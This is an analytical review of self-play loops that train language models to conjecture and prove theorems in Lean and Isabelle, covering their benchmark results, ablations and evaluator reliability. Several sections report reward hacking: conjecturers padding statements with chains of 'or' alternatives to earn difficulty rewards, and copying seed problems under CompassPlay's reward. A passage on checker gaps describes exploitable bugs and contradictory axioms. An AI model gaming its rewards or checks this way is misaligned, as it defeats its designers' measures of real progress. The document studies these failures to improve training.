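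*Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (Ota, Osa and Harada, 2026) describes a system that starts from only the three axioms and one inference rule of a propositional logic and builds up a stock of lemmas. After each generation of training, it selects theorems that are not special cases of others and that the current prover seldom proves again. Later proofs can use each of these as a single step. The system found tens of thousands of theorems and proved some human benchmark problems, and its lemmas helped ordinary language models find proofs.

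Reusing lemmas comes closer to recursive improvement than retraining alone does, since a lemma from one generation can shorten the searches of the next. But the experiment used propositional logic, where a truth table can decide any statement given enough time, so it doesn't show whether accumulated lemmas would keep helping in richer mathematics.

### The Self-play Theorem Prover

Dong and Ma started from models already trained on a great deal of mathematics, rather than from scratch. They also trained the conjecturer on human examples before the loop began. They searched the files of a formal proof library for a lemma followed by two theorems whose proofs both use it. They then trained the model to write the second theorem when given the lemma and the first theorem with its proof, in effect teaching it to predict what else a mathematician would prove with the same lemma.

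In one of their examples, the conjecturer received the lemma that a² ≥ 0 and a seed, meaning a target problem that the system had already proved. The seed was an inequality about three non-negative numbers that sum to 1:

a² + b² + c² ≤ 1/4 + a³ + b³ + c³.

The conjecturer responded with another inequality, for positive numbers with the same sum:

a³/(ab) + b³/(bc) + c³/(ca) ≥ 1 − a² − b² − c².

This is true but weak. The left side simplifies to a²/b + b²/c + c²/a, which is always at least 1, so the squares on the right are unnecessary. It may still be useful as practice in handling inequalities.

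Some lemmas, such as a² ≥ 0, are used in many proofs, so Dong and Ma capped how often each lemma could appear among the seeds. They also included seeds with a trivial lemma, which did not steer the conjecturer in any particular direction.

The main run, in Lean, lasted 48 rounds and produced 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs. The loop proved about 25,400 statements, or 28.5%, of LeanWorkbook, the machine-translated collection that supplied most of its target problems. The best earlier result was 13.2%, from a system that used expert iteration.

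That earlier system used a different model and searched for proofs one step at a time, so the doubling does not measure the value of conjecturing. Dong and Ma ran a fairer comparison, in which expert iteration started from the same model as the loop and had the same number of attempts per round. The loop proved more of the target problems, even though it spent half of its attempts on its own conjectures and expert iteration could spend all of its attempts on the targets. The loop also beat an improved version of expert iteration that trained on a more varied set of proofs.

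The gains carried over to problems outside the target set. On miniF2F, a benchmark of mostly competition problems, the final model proved 65.0% of the test statements with 3,200 attempts at each. DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning, applied to the same base model, had reached 54.9% with the same number of attempts and 60.2% with 102,400. Part of the loop's lead came from training on miniF2F's separate validation problems, but a version trained without them still reached 61.1%. The lead was smaller on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate theorems, where the model scored 23.9% against 22.0%. On PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, the model solved 8 of 644.

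### Where the gain came from

A second run, in Isabelle, shows why conjecturing helped. It started from Llemma-7b, a more general mathematical model, and lasted 58 rounds. Dong and Ma switched off Isabelle's strongest automatic tactics to save computing time, so the run's scores can't be compared with those in Lean.

When the loop had proved 11.4% of the target problems, about 79,000 remained. The prover attempted each of these 32 times, and the checker accepted 131 of the 2.5 million attempts, or one in 19,000. By contrast, the prover found a proof for at least 47% of the generated conjectures. The first rate counts attempts and the second counts statements, but even if each of the 131 proofs was for a different problem, the prover gained a proof to learn from on only 0.17% of the unproved problems.

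Dong and Ma also took two saved versions of the model from this run and continued each with either expert iteration or sampling without further training. The self-play loop did better from both starting points. This is good evidence that the conjectures kept the prover learning after the target problems no longer yielded enough accepted proofs.

Whether the conjectures' proofs help with other problems is a better test of their value than a high pass rate. Dong and Ma retrained the final Lean model from its base twice, once with the accepted proofs of conjectures and once without them. With 128 attempts per problem, including these proofs raised the score on miniF2F from 58.3% to 61.2% and on ProofNet from 17.4% to 19.5%, or by roughly seven and four problems respectively. The conjectures therefore taught the model something transferable, but this direct effect was modest. They were probably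 more valuable during the run, when they helped the prover solve more target problems, whose proofs then entered the training data.

The 28.5% figure understates the share of provable statements that the loop proved. Dong and Ma checked 20 of the unproved LeanWorkbook statements by hand and found that 13 were unprovable. One was the claim that f(f(x) + 1) = f(x) + 1 for every function f, presumably because the original problem had stated a condition on f elsewhere. Another was a claim about matrices that is false for complex numbers. From this sample they estimate that a perfect prover would score between 38.7% and 68.5%. The loop had therefore proved roughly two fifths to three quarters of the provable statements, and a sample of 20 is too small to give a narrower range.

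### Self-Guided Self-Play

Bailey and colleagues designed their algorithm, Self-Guided Self-Play, for longer runs. The prover, the conjecturer and the Guide all start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but the Guide never learns. Its score, which multiplies the difficulty score in the conjecturer's reward, is

R_guide = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)).

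Relevance to the target is scored from 0 to 5 and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the statement has unnecessary premises and 0 otherwise. A conjecture that the prover proves once in eight attempts, with a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no redundancy, gets a reward of 0.875 × 6 = 5.25. With a complexity of 3 or 4, the same conjecture would get no reward. This is meant to stop the conjecturer from making its statements hard by making them convoluted. The rewards in each batch are then rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

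The loop used no new human proofs, but it depended on outside help. Bailey and colleagues developed the Guide's instructions by watching a long trial run and telling the Guide to mark down the faults they found in the conjectures. The base model also followed the required answer format only about half the time, so they trained the Guide on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini. Human judgement of what makes a good conjecture was therefore built into the loop at the start and stayed fixed.

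They also chose hard target problems. They started with a large collection of machine-translated statements and removed those that earlier provers proved easily. They then had one of those provers try to prove the negation of each remaining statement, and dropped any it refuted. They drew 5,000 of the rest at random, and GPT-5 mini discarded those it judged unprovable. This left 3,323 problems, ranging from school to undergraduate mathematics. The prover made eight attempts at each problem in every round.

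After 200 rounds, the system had solved more of these problems than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 could solve in four attempts each (pass@4). But the small model made 1,600 attempts at any problem that stayed unsolved for all 200 rounds, and it trained on related problems throughout. Bailey and colleagues include the large model only as a reference point. The result shows how much a long run can get out of a small model, but it is weak evidence of which model would do better on a new problem.

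The more informative comparison is with reinforcement learning on the target problems alone, where the prover trains on its accepted proofs without added conjectures. Bailey and colleagues tuned three versions of this baseline and kept the best. The self-play loop passed that baseline's projected ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds. They estimate that the loop's ceiling is 7% higher than the baseline's.

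Self-Guided Self-Play overtook the older Self-play Theorem Prover on the same targets only after about a million generations (a generation is one output of the model, usually a proof attempt). A comparison that ended at half a million would have favoured the older design.

### The problems that the baseline never solved

The baseline left 1,346 of the 3,323 problems unsolved. The loop solved about 130 of these, or almost 10%, and Bailey and colleagues report steady progress on them from the start of the run. This is their best evidence that conjecturing lets a prover solve more problems, rather than the same problems sooner.

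The baseline stopped after 4 million generations and the loop after 8 million. The loop used some of its generations on conjectures, so the gap in attempts at the hard target problems was smaller. With 3,323 problems and eight attempts per round, 4 million generations give each problem about 1,200 attempts. The loop went through the targets more than 230 times, so it made about 1,850 attempts at each problem it hadn't solved. With another 650 attempts per problem, the baseline would probably have solved some of the 1,346 too.

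The comparison of 10% against 0% also overstates the loop's advantage because of a selection effect. The hard problems are by definition those that one baseline run failed to solve, so that run scores zero on them. Proof search involves a good deal of luck, and a second run of the same baseline would almost certainly solve a few of them. A fair test would use one baseline run to pick the hard problems and compare the loop with another. Still, the steady progress makes it unlikely that luck explains all of the advantage.

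Bailey and colleagues looked for a more direct link between conjectures and solutions. They found that, for the last 300 targets solved, the prover had trained on more and more related conjectures in the lead-up to each solution. One would expect this whether or not the conjectures helped the prover reach the targets, because a prover that is getting better at some kind of problem will start to prove the simpler variants shortly before it proves the target.

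### What the fitted ceiling means

The estimate of a 7% higher ceiling comes from a curve that Bailey and colleagues fitted to the share of targets solved at least once. If C is the number of generations so far, the curve is

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

The curve starts near R₀, the initial share, and approaches A, the ceiling, as C grows. It is halfway between them at C = C_mid, and B determines how sharply it rises. If B were 1, the curve would cover 90% of the distance from R₀ to A at nine times C_mid and 99% at ninety-nine times C_mid, so the last few problems would take most of the computation.

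Every curve of this form levels off, so fitting one can only estimate how high the ceiling is, not whether there is one. This is reasonable for a share of a fixed set, since no method can solve more than 100% of the problems. But it means that the fitted ceiling isn't evidence that the loop itself has a limit. A good fit in the middle of the range doesn't prove much either, because the curve there is nearly a straight line against the logarithm of C, and steady logarithmic growth with no ceiling would look almost the same.

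The estimate holds up under Bailey and colleagues' checks. They left out the first 100,000 generations, when progress was unusually fast. When they also removed the last 30% of the data, the estimated ceiling fell by 1.6%, and when they fitted the curve to random halves of the data, the estimate varied by about 1.1%. They advise caution about differences smaller than that and treat the fit as a supplement to long runs. The checks assume that the curve has the right shape and test whether the data determine the ceiling.

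The estimated ceiling of 67.1%, or about 2,230 problems, is also higher than anything the loop has reached. The loop solved at most about 135 of the 1,346 hard problems, so even if it solved all of the other 1,977, its total after 8 million generations was no higher than about 2,110, or 63.5%. At least 120 of the projected solutions are therefore still an extrapolation.

### A later run on the same problems

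*CompassPlay* (September 2026) describes another long run with the same 3,323 targets and base model. As in the Self-play Theorem Prover, the conjecturer starts from a target the prover has already solved, called the seed, but its reward is different. Training on a proof shifts the model's parameters in a direction given by the gradient. The reward is 1 if the directions for the conjecture's proofs and the seed's proof coincide, and 0 if they are unrelated. The theory is that training on a useful conjecture changes the prover in the same way as training on a problem people care about. The easiest way to match the seed is to copy it, and in one version 96% of the eligible conjectures were near-copies by round 75. The final version therefore multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks as the conjecture's wording gets closer to the seed's.

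After 150 rounds, *CompassPlay* had solved 2,031 targets, against 2,010 for a loop that rewarded difficulty alone. With one run per method, a gap of 21 targets could easily be chance. More strikingly, *CompassPlay* had matched the other loop's final total by round 93, using 40% less processor time (2,787 hours against 4,652).

Both numbers reflect how flat the curves had become, because when progress is this slow, a lead of a few problems amounts to a lead of many rounds. Between rounds 93 and 150, the better loop solved only about 21 more problems. In that time the prover made nearly 600,000 attempts at the roughly 1,300 unsolved targets, at eight per target each round, or about 28,000 attempts for each new solution.

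The run supports one premise of the argument for recursion, that the choice of conjectures affects how fast the prover improves. But the improvement in the conjecturer came from researchers rewriting its reward, not from the loop itself.

The totals are also close to those of Bailey and colleagues, whose baseline solved 1,977 problems and whose loop solved at most about 2,110. Several methods thus solved between 59% and 64% of the same set. Most of the remaining problems may be unprovable, or they may be beyond any 7-billion-parameter model that starts from this base. Without an independent check of the unsolved problems, like the one Dong and Ma made for their sample of 20, we cannot tell whether a loop has reached the limit of its ability or has run out of provable problems.

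### The limits of a fixed set of targets

All of these totals count a problem as solved if the checker accepted a proof of it at any point in the run. Such a count never falls, even if the prover later loses the ability to solve the problem, and it can rise without any learning. Suppose a model that never trains has a one-in-a-thousand chance of proving a certain statement on each attempt. After 200 rounds of eight attempts, it has an 80% chance of having proved it at least once. Comparing the totals with plain sampling helps distinguish learning from repeated attempts, as does the rising share of targets that the prover of Bailey and colleagues solved within a single round.

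Some solved problems may be worth little. GPT-5 mini screened the targets under instructions to treat a problem with contradictory premises as solvable, because anything follows from a contradiction. The checker correctly accepts such a proof, but the success has no mathematical content.

With suitable controls, a run on a fixed set of problems can show that a loop solves some that neither its starting model nor a baseline with equal resources does. The runs so far provide reasonable evidence of this. But a fixed set is a poor test of whether progress can continue, because the supply of problems runs out. The prover tends to solve the easiest problems first, so each new solution takes more attempts than the last, even if the prover is improving as fast as ever. The slowdown in these runs is therefore only weak evidence against recursive improvement, and none of the runs provides evidence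 for it. Testing for acceleration would require giving the loop new problems of equal difficulty at regular intervals and checking whether it needed fewer attempts each time.

A fixed set also ignores the conjectures themselves, and in the definition of Hughes and colleagues it is the stream of new products that makes a system open-ended. One can study that stream by testing old and new provers on each batch of invented problems. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *GAR*, did this in a short run in which one model merges two human problems into a harder one, another translates the result into Lean and a prover attempts it. (The loop in *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) does something similar for computer programs, with a model that invents specifications and a verifier that checks whether the code meets them.) The table gives the share of correct proofs on five successive batches:

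| Batch | Prover before training | Prover trained in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| 2 | 16.5% | 23.7% |
| 3 | 11.6% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 7.6% | 20.1% |
| 5 | 7.7% | 21.8% |

The original prover did much worse on the later batches, so the problems had become harder for it, while the trained prover roughly kept up from the third batch on. Another prover trained the same way, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, improved from 70.5% to 74.2% on miniF2F and from 22.6% to 25.8% on ProofNet, which makes it less likely that the added difficulty was all artificial. But Wang and colleagues drew their material from nearly 800,000 human problems, and five batches are too few to show whether progress would level off. The longest runs could show this, but their progress has mostly been measured on targets chosen at the start.

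## Why the loops stall although every accepted proof is correct

A loop may stall because its target problems run out, but it can also stall because its conjectures stop being useful while many targets remain unsolved. Bailey and colleagues examined this with ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system and run it again. They kept the target problems and the base model the same throughout:

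| Variant | Does the conjecturer see an unsolved target? | Does the conjecturer train? | Does the Guide score conjectures? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Best, with a projected ceiling of 67.1% |
| No Guide | Yes | Yes | No | Second, with a projected ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen conjecturer | Yes | No | No | Third, but above the baseline |
| No target shown | No | Yes | No | No better than the baseline |

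The baseline is reinforcement learning on the target problems alone. The proof checker worked the same way in every variant, so the differences must come from which statements the prover trained on.

### Difficulty without depth

Without the Guide, the conjecturer was rewarded only for difficulty, so it received the highest reward for statements that the prover could only just prove. At about 4 million generations, past the midpoint of the run, the conjectures began to turn into long chains of alternatives joined by "or". Eventually more than 80% had this form, compared with fewer than 10% of the target problems, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long as those of the targets.

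Adding alternatives to a statement is probably an easy way for a conjecturer to earn a reward for difficulty. Strengthening a statement risks making it false, and a false statement earns nothing. Adding an alternative carries no such risk, because "P or Q" is true whenever P is. Suppose the prover proves P in 60% of its attempts, so that P alone would earn at most 0.4. The conjecturer instead writes "P or Q or R or S or T", where the prover has no hope of proving any of the last four. If the prover picks one of the five at random to work on, it succeeds in 12% of its attempts, and the reward rises to 0.88. The statement is now harder for the prover but contains no new mathematics for it to learn.

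The checker rightly accepts a proof of such a statement, and the prover then trains on it. The prover learns to find the one feasible alternative in a long list, which few of the targets require. Without the Guide, the prover received far more solvable conjectures than in the full system, yet it solved fewer targets. Dong and Ma had argued that conjectures help because they yield accepted proofs when the targets no longer do. That still seems right, but the number of accepted proofs is a poor measure of how much a prover learns.

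The Guide blocks this shortcut by giving a score of zero to any conclusion it rates as highly complex. The full system's conjectures stayed about as long as the targets and contained about as many alternatives. In round 195, for a target about side lengths, the full system wrote a related statement that assumed an order among the sides. A case-by-case proof of the target needs that assumption. For the same target, the variant without the Guide wrote a convoluted chain of alternatives.

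The effect on solved targets is less certain than the effect on the conjectures. The projected ceilings differ by 1.6 percentage points, or about 53 problems. Bailey and colleagues urge caution about differences below 1.1%, and this one is larger, but both ceilings are estimates. If each varies by 1.1 points, their difference varies by about 1.6, which is as large as the gap. The full system's lead at every point in training is more persuasive, although successive points on a cumulative curve are not independent.

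### The contribution of unsolved targets

In the variant where the conjecturer saw no target, it received a fixed prompt to write an interesting, non-trivial theorem from a random area of mathematics. It learned to write statements that were provable but hard for the prover, yet training on them did not help the prover with the targets.

The variant without the Guide also rewarded difficulty alone, but it gave the conjecturer an unsolved target each time, and it clearly beat the baseline. Most of the benefit of conjecturing in this system therefore came from the list of human problems, and the Guide added less.

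It is less clear why the targets matter so much. They direct the conjecturer toward relevant mathematics, but they also give it more than a thousand different starting points instead of one fixed prompt. Starting the conjecturer from random theorems unrelated to the targets would show how much of the benefit comes from variety alone. Bailey and colleagues do not report such a test.

The same problem occurs in loops outside mathematics. *GASP*, which describes a self-play loop for programming, notes that a problem can be hard without being interesting or informative. It uses a similar remedy, adding real problems that are hard for the model as "goalposts" for the invented ones.

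### A conjecturer that stands still and a prover that repeats itself

Freezing the conjecturer keeps it from degenerating under the wrong reward, but its conjectures become less useful as the prover improves. In the frozen variant, the conjecturer kept receiving unsolved targets, but its parameters never changed. The prover learned from its conjectures at first. As the prover improved, it proved more and more of them in over half of its attempts, and the loop excludes such easy statements from training. The conjecturer kept writing the same kind of statements, so the supply of useful ones shrank until little more than the baseline remained.

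The frozen variant did worse than the variant without the Guide, and they differed only in that the latter's conjecturer kept training. This is the most direct evidence so far that a learning conjecturer takes the prover further, which the case for recursive improvement needs. The learning conjecturer did better even though it eventually collapsed into chains of alternatives. But its advantage came from keeping pace with the prover, and the comparison does not suggest that the prover's gains came faster as the run went on.

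The prover can also stall the loop. In another experiment, Bailey and colleagues trained the prover with CISPO, which compares several attempts at the same statement, then makes the accepted proofs more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The prover soon wrote nearly the same proof on every attempt.

This matters because the conjecturer's reward depends on pass rates between 0 and 1. Suppose a prover whose attempts vary has a 25% chance of proving each statement in a large group on any given attempt. In eight attempts at one statement, it succeeds twice on average and fails every time only about 10% of the time. If the prover instead always repeats its first attempt, all eight attempts succeed for a quarter of the statements and all eight fail for the rest. The average success rate is still 25%, but every pass rate is now 0 or 1, so the difficulty reward is always zero and the conjecturer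 no longer receives any information about which statements are within reach.

With CISPO, adding the conjecturer and the Guide barely changed the projected ceiling. The main run used a method that trains only on accepted proofs of statements with a pass rate of at most one half, and the prover's variety stayed stable. When the same method was used on the target problems alone, the prover slowly lost variety. Bailey and colleagues suggest that a steady supply of new conjectures preserves the prover's variety, which keeps the conjecturer's reward informative. They also expect that CISPO could work with an added reward for variety, so this kind of stall looks like an avoidable engineering problem.

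### Earlier defences in the Self-play Theorem Prover

Dong and Ma had already seen milder forms of these failures. In their early experiments, most conjectures turned into algebraic manipulation after a few rounds, even when the seeds came from number theory. One cause was the large share of inequalities among the target problems. A more general cause is that if each conjecture's reward doesn't depend on the others, the best strategy is to find the statement with the highest reward and write it repeatedly.

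The main remedy was to make a conjecture's training weight depend on the whole batch. Each unproved target adds an equal share of weight to the conjecture most similar to it, based on the model's numerical representations of the two statements. Suppose a batch has eight conjectures about inequalities and two about number theory, while half of the unproved targets are about number theory. If each target is most similar to a conjecture on its own topic, the two number theory conjectures together receive half of the weight instead of a fifth. A conjecture that isn't the closest match for any target receives no weight. A cap of roughly three times the average weight keeps any one conjecture from dominating.

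The defence against padding is an "elegance" filter. It divides the length of each conjecture's shortest accepted proof by the length of its statement, then removes the fifth of the batch with the lowest ratios. A 200-character statement with a 100-character proof has a ratio of 0.5. Adding 800 characters of irrelevant alternatives to the statement lowers the ratio to about 0.1, because the proof hardly changes.

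This filter would catch an occasional chain of alternatives, but it always removes the same share of the batch. If four fifths of the conjectures are padded, as in the later experiment without the Guide, at least three quarters of the padded ones will survive. The filter also misses contrived statements with long proofs.

The difficulty reward and the reward in *CompassPlay* both measured something that usually accompanies a useful conjecture. In each case the conjecturer learned to score well with conjectures that weren't useful, by chaining alternatives under the difficulty reward and by copying its seeds in *CompassPlay*.

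### What a proof assistant can test about a statement

A proof assistant offers some help in choosing statements. *LeanConjecturer* (Onda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) generated 12,289 conjectures from 40 files of Mathlib, Lean's main library of formal mathematics, and kept the 3,776 that were well formed and that a standard automatic tactic, aesop, could not prove. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) describes a loop that also tests for novelty. It discards a conjecture if a Lean command finds an existing theorem that already proves it.

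These tests remove malformed, trivial and duplicate statements, but a long chain of alternatives joined by "or" can pass all of them, because it can be well formed, absent from the library, provable and too hard for the automatic tactic.

Poesia and colleagues trace the difficulty to a difference between mathematics and board games. The rules of chess set the starting position and determine who wins, whereas the rules of a formal system determine whether a proof is correct but not which statement to work on. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) adds that the simplest substitute for the missing rule, a reward for reaching anything new, works for learning a maze but not for mathematics, where only some new results are interesting.

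A program might be able to measure the value of a statement, for instance by counting how often later proofs use it or by testing whether training on it improves the prover. But any such measure has to be added to the checker, and an accepted proof does not guarantee that the measure captures what people value.

Correct answers are not a reliable sign of good training material. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) studied a loop that works in ordinary language, without a checker. A teacher model writes questions with answers, and a student model trains on them. One kind of teacher was rewarded for questions that were moderately difficult for the student, and the other for questions that, after training, improved the student's results on hard competition problems. Another language model later judged the answers fully correct for 55% of the questions from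 the difficulty-based teachers, but for only 33% of a set selected for the student progress it had produced. Students still did better with the second set.

The likely explanation is how varied the questions were. By one measure, 128 questions from the untrained teacher covered the equivalent of about 35 distinct concepts. Teachers rewarded for progress stayed between 32 and 35, while those rewarded for difficulty fell to 11. This shows that a set of questions can have more correct answers and still teach less, but not that errors are harmless in formal proofs or over long runs.

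### What people still supply

The research loops differ in how much they take from outside:

| System | Starting material | Source of relevance | Rules and judgements set by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimo (Poesia and colleagues) | Axioms, an untrained model and an environment that lists the legal proof steps | None during training | The hardest 10% of proved statements in a batch count as "hard", the easiest 50% as "trivial" |
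| Self-play Theorem Prover (Dong and Ma) | A model trained on formal proofs, and Mathlib | About 89,000 translated problems and two benchmark validation sets | Pass-rate limits, the lemma rule, the elegance filter and the weighting towards unproved targets |
| Self-Guided Self-Play (Bailey and colleagues) | A stronger model trained on formal proofs, and sample Guide outputs from GPT-4.1 mini | 3,323 targets that earlier provers and GPT-5 mini had screened | The Guide's instructions, the difficulty reward and penalties for overlong outputs |
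| LeanConjecturer (Onda and colleagues) | Language models | 40 Mathlib files | The test with the aesop tactic |
| *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* | Language models and Mathlib | A library given in the prompt | A handwritten prompt and the novelty test |

People also stepped in while some of these systems were being developed or run. Besides revising the Guide's instructions by hand, Bailey and colleagues gave no reward for proofs that used the Lean tactic `try`, because the prover kept getting stuck in infinite loops with it. Halfway through their 48 rounds in Lean, Dong and Ma raised the weight of the benchmark validation problems in the matching from 1 to 128, which steered the conjecturer towards those problems. They also periodically retrained the model from its original base on all the proofs accepted so far, because it could forget earlier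 skills.

These inputs are consistent with the claim that a loop can improve without new human solutions, since nobody wrote proofs for it while it ran. They cast more doubt on the claim that the tasks stay new and worth solving. Minimo had the least outside guidance, and its conjectures grew harder mainly by growing longer. In the other two systems that trained a conjecturer, human targets and human criteria of quality kept the conjectures relevant. A fixed list of targets can do this only while it contains unsolved problems within the system's reach. To continue beyond its list, a loop would need another way to keep its conjectures relevant.

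The stalls also bear on the claim that each gain makes later gains easier. The reward, filters and training algorithm stay fixed during a run, so the loop could not respond when the conjecturer found a way around its reward. Researchers noticed the problem and designed a better reward for the next run. Much of the improvement in the training method has therefore happened outside the loops.

One difficulty of working without a checker also arises in Lean. The checker verifies that each proof is correct, but Self-Guided Self-Play depends on a fallible judge to choose which proofs are worth having.

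### Training the judge

An optimist would reply that a loop could learn what makes a statement useful, just as it learns to prove statements. Bailey and colleagues expect that a frozen Guide will not be enough for the hardest problems, because different stepping stones become helpful as the prover improves. They propose training the Guide on the history of the run. A conjecture would score highly if it soon led to a solution of its target, and the Guide would learn to predict these scores.

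The experiment by Sundaram and colleagues is evidence that this could work. Their successful teacher never saw the hard problems. It wrote questions in batches of 64, copies of the student trained on each batch for ten steps, and the teacher's reward was the average change in their accuracy on the hard problems. The researchers took a set of competition problems that the original model had failed to solve in 128 attempts each and split it into a training half and a test half. Students trained directly on the training half solved about 10% of the test half within 32 attempts. Adding the teacher's questions raised this to about 19%. One of three teachers rewarded for difficulty wrote questions that led to little or no progress.

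The reward remained tied to human problems, though, and it took a lot of compute because every update to the teacher required training many students. The experiment used a small model with 3 billion parameters, and no run advanced the student's starting point more than four times. The untrained teacher also sometimes wrote sets of questions that were just as useful, so training mostly made an existing skill more reliable. The teacher might need to acquire new skills to sustain a long run.

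In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) trained the judgement of what is interesting. Their system, FERMAT, uses 13 handwritten rules to build new definitions and conjectures from a few starting concepts. A language model wrote short programs that scored how interesting each new item was, and an evolutionary search kept and varied the programs that worked best. In one-minute runs starting from basic arithmetic, FERMAT rediscovered an average of 4.4 items from a list of 180 in number theory when it chose steps at random, 8.6 with the best handwritten measure, and about 24 with the best evolved programs.

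This loop also still depends on outside input, now in the form of 180 items that people took from a textbook. The learned measures overrated the concept of equality, which is useful at the start, and so filled the theory with redundant or vacuous statements. One version of the search saved successful pieces of code for reuse. From two of the three starting points, it improved faster at first but then levelled off below the version without reuse, because the language model kept producing variations on the saved pieces. A loop that trains its own judge can therefore lose variety in its standards as well as in its conjectures.

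A Guide trained on the history of a run could also learn to reward easy variants of problems that the prover was about to solve anyway, because solutions follow those variants without being caused by them. Measuring the effect of each conjecture by training with and without it, roughly as Sundaram and colleagues do for whole batches, would avoid this mistake but take much more compute. Neither method provides a direct score for a target that no version of the prover ever solves. For those targets, where its advice matters most, the Guide would have to extrapolate from easier problems.

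Finally, a Guide that learns is harder to audit. The frozen Guide's scores stayed high throughout the main run and the conjectures stayed short, which is encouraging. But the Guide's instructions penalise complicated conclusions, so the conjectures' length is not an independent test of their quality. A trained Guide's scores would be even harder to interpret, since either better conjectures or more lenient scoring could raise them. Distinguishing these would require a measure that neither the Guide nor the conjecturer could influence, such as progress on human-written problems kept out of the loop.

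## Training loops with a perfect, a faulty or no checker

The loops in Lean and Isabelle stalled even though their training data was correct. Most other training loops score answers by running code, taking a vote among the model's own answers or asking a judge. Each of these methods sometimes accepts a wrong answer, so the training data may contain errors. Comparing these loops with the formal ones gives some idea of what the checker contributes, although few experiments change only the checker.

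### What a sound checker guarantees

A proof checker is perfect only in the sense that logicians call sound, which means it never accepts a supposed proof of a statement that doesn't follow from the axioms. A true statement may have no proof, or a proof that no model finds, so a training loop with a sound checker misses some truths. This slows the loop down, but it never trains on a false proof.

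In practice this guarantee has three gaps. The first is that a Lean file can assume something without proving it. The file can add its own axioms, including ones that contradict the rest, or use the placeholder `sorry` where a proof should be, and Lean only issues a warning for `sorry`. A training loop can close this gap fairly easily, because Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, including the one behind `sorry`.

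Software bugs are harder to rule out. A bug in the kernel, or in the program that reads the kernel's output, could let a false proof pass, and a model that makes hundreds of millions of attempts has many chances to trigger it.

Finally, a formal statement may not mean what its writer intended. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0, and the familiar rule that (a − b) + b = a is false. A problem whose translation relies on that rule may be unprovable, and the same convention may make another problem trivial.

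A proof of a mistranslated statement is still valid, so the prover learns nothing false from it, though it may learn nothing useful either. An exploitable bug or a contradictory axiom is much worse, because the prover can use the same trick to prove any statement. Once the prover found that trick, it would soon be training on almost nothing but proofs that use it.

### How a small error rate turns into drift

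Suppose a judge accepts every correct answer but also accepts a share f of the wrong ones. If a share p of the attempts is correct, the wrong share of the accepted data is

f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + p).

| Correct attempts (p) | Wrong share of accepted data, f = 1% | Wrong share, f = 0.1% | Wrong share, sound checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 33% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.002 | 83% | 33% | 0% |

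The errors concentrate on hard problems, which a self-play loop selects for. In Dong and Ma's Isabelle run, the checker at one stage accepted 131 of 2.5 million attempts at unproved target problems. A judge that accepted 1% of wrong proofs (f = 1%) would have added about 25,000 false ones. To keep false proofs below 10% of those accepted, the judge could accept no more than about one wrong proof in 170,000.

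A faulty judge would also teach the conjecturer to write false statements. With a sound checker, a false statement has a pass rate of zero, so the conjecturer gets no reward for it. With f = 1% and 32 attempts, there is a 28% chance that the judge accepts at least one "proof" of it. The statement then looks barely provable, and the conjecturer gets the highest reward for statements of that kind.

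The damage from the judge's errors depends on whether they are random. Suppose p = 0.002, f = 1%, and after each round the model gives the accepted answers in the proportions in which the judge accepted them. If each wrong answer has an independent 1% chance of acceptance, correct answers make up 17% of the model's output after one round, 95% after two and more than 99.9% after three. The share rises because even this poor judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, and the effect compounds with each round.

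Now suppose that the judge always accepts one kind of mistake, which makes up 1% of the wrong answers. After one round the correct share is again 17%. But from then on, the judge accepts everything the model produces, so the share stays at 17%.

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) cites two results for fixed sets of problems that fit the random case. Rad and colleagues proved that training goes wrong only when the evaluator accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones. Plesner and colleagues found that a model trained with up to 15% wrong verdicts reached most of the performance it would have had with all verdicts correct. A self-play loop has less chance to recover, because its conjecturer keeps moving on to problems where p is low.

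A sound checker sets f to zero, which is why Zenil exempts formal mathematics from his argument for decline.

### A ranking of evaluators

Chen and colleagues, in their survey of self-improvement, rank evaluators by reliability, from formal verifiers at the top to a model's unaided assessment of its own work at the bottom. They observe that the amount of self-improvement that systems have demonstrated follows this ranking. A rough version for the loops discussed here looks like this:

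| Evaluator | What acceptance establishes | How a wrong answer gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The proof follows from the axioms | Software bugs, added axioms |
| Running a program | The program gave this output on this occasion | Outputs that vary between runs, tests that miss a fault |
| Separate judge | The answer looks right to another model | Blind spots, wording that raises the score |
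| Majority vote | The model gives this answer more often than any other | Common mistakes |
| The model's own assessment | The model rates its own answer highly | Overconfidence, scoring that becomes more lenient |

The order of the middle rows could change on some tasks. The link between the ranking and success is also hard to interpret, because tasks with strong evaluators usually have clear right answers, which makes them easier to learn with any evaluator.

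### Loops that run code

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses Python in place of a proof checker. The model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to obtain the output. The model then has to work out the program, the input or the output from the other two, and Python scores its answer. The model gets the highest reward for setting tasks that it can only just solve, much as the conjecturer of Bailey and colleagues does.

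A coding model with 7 billion parameters trained only on program puzzles that it set itself, and its scores on mathematics benchmarks rose by 15.2 points on average. Across three coding models, larger models had larger overall gains, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. A training loop can therefore improve a model without outside problems or a proof checker, at least for a while.

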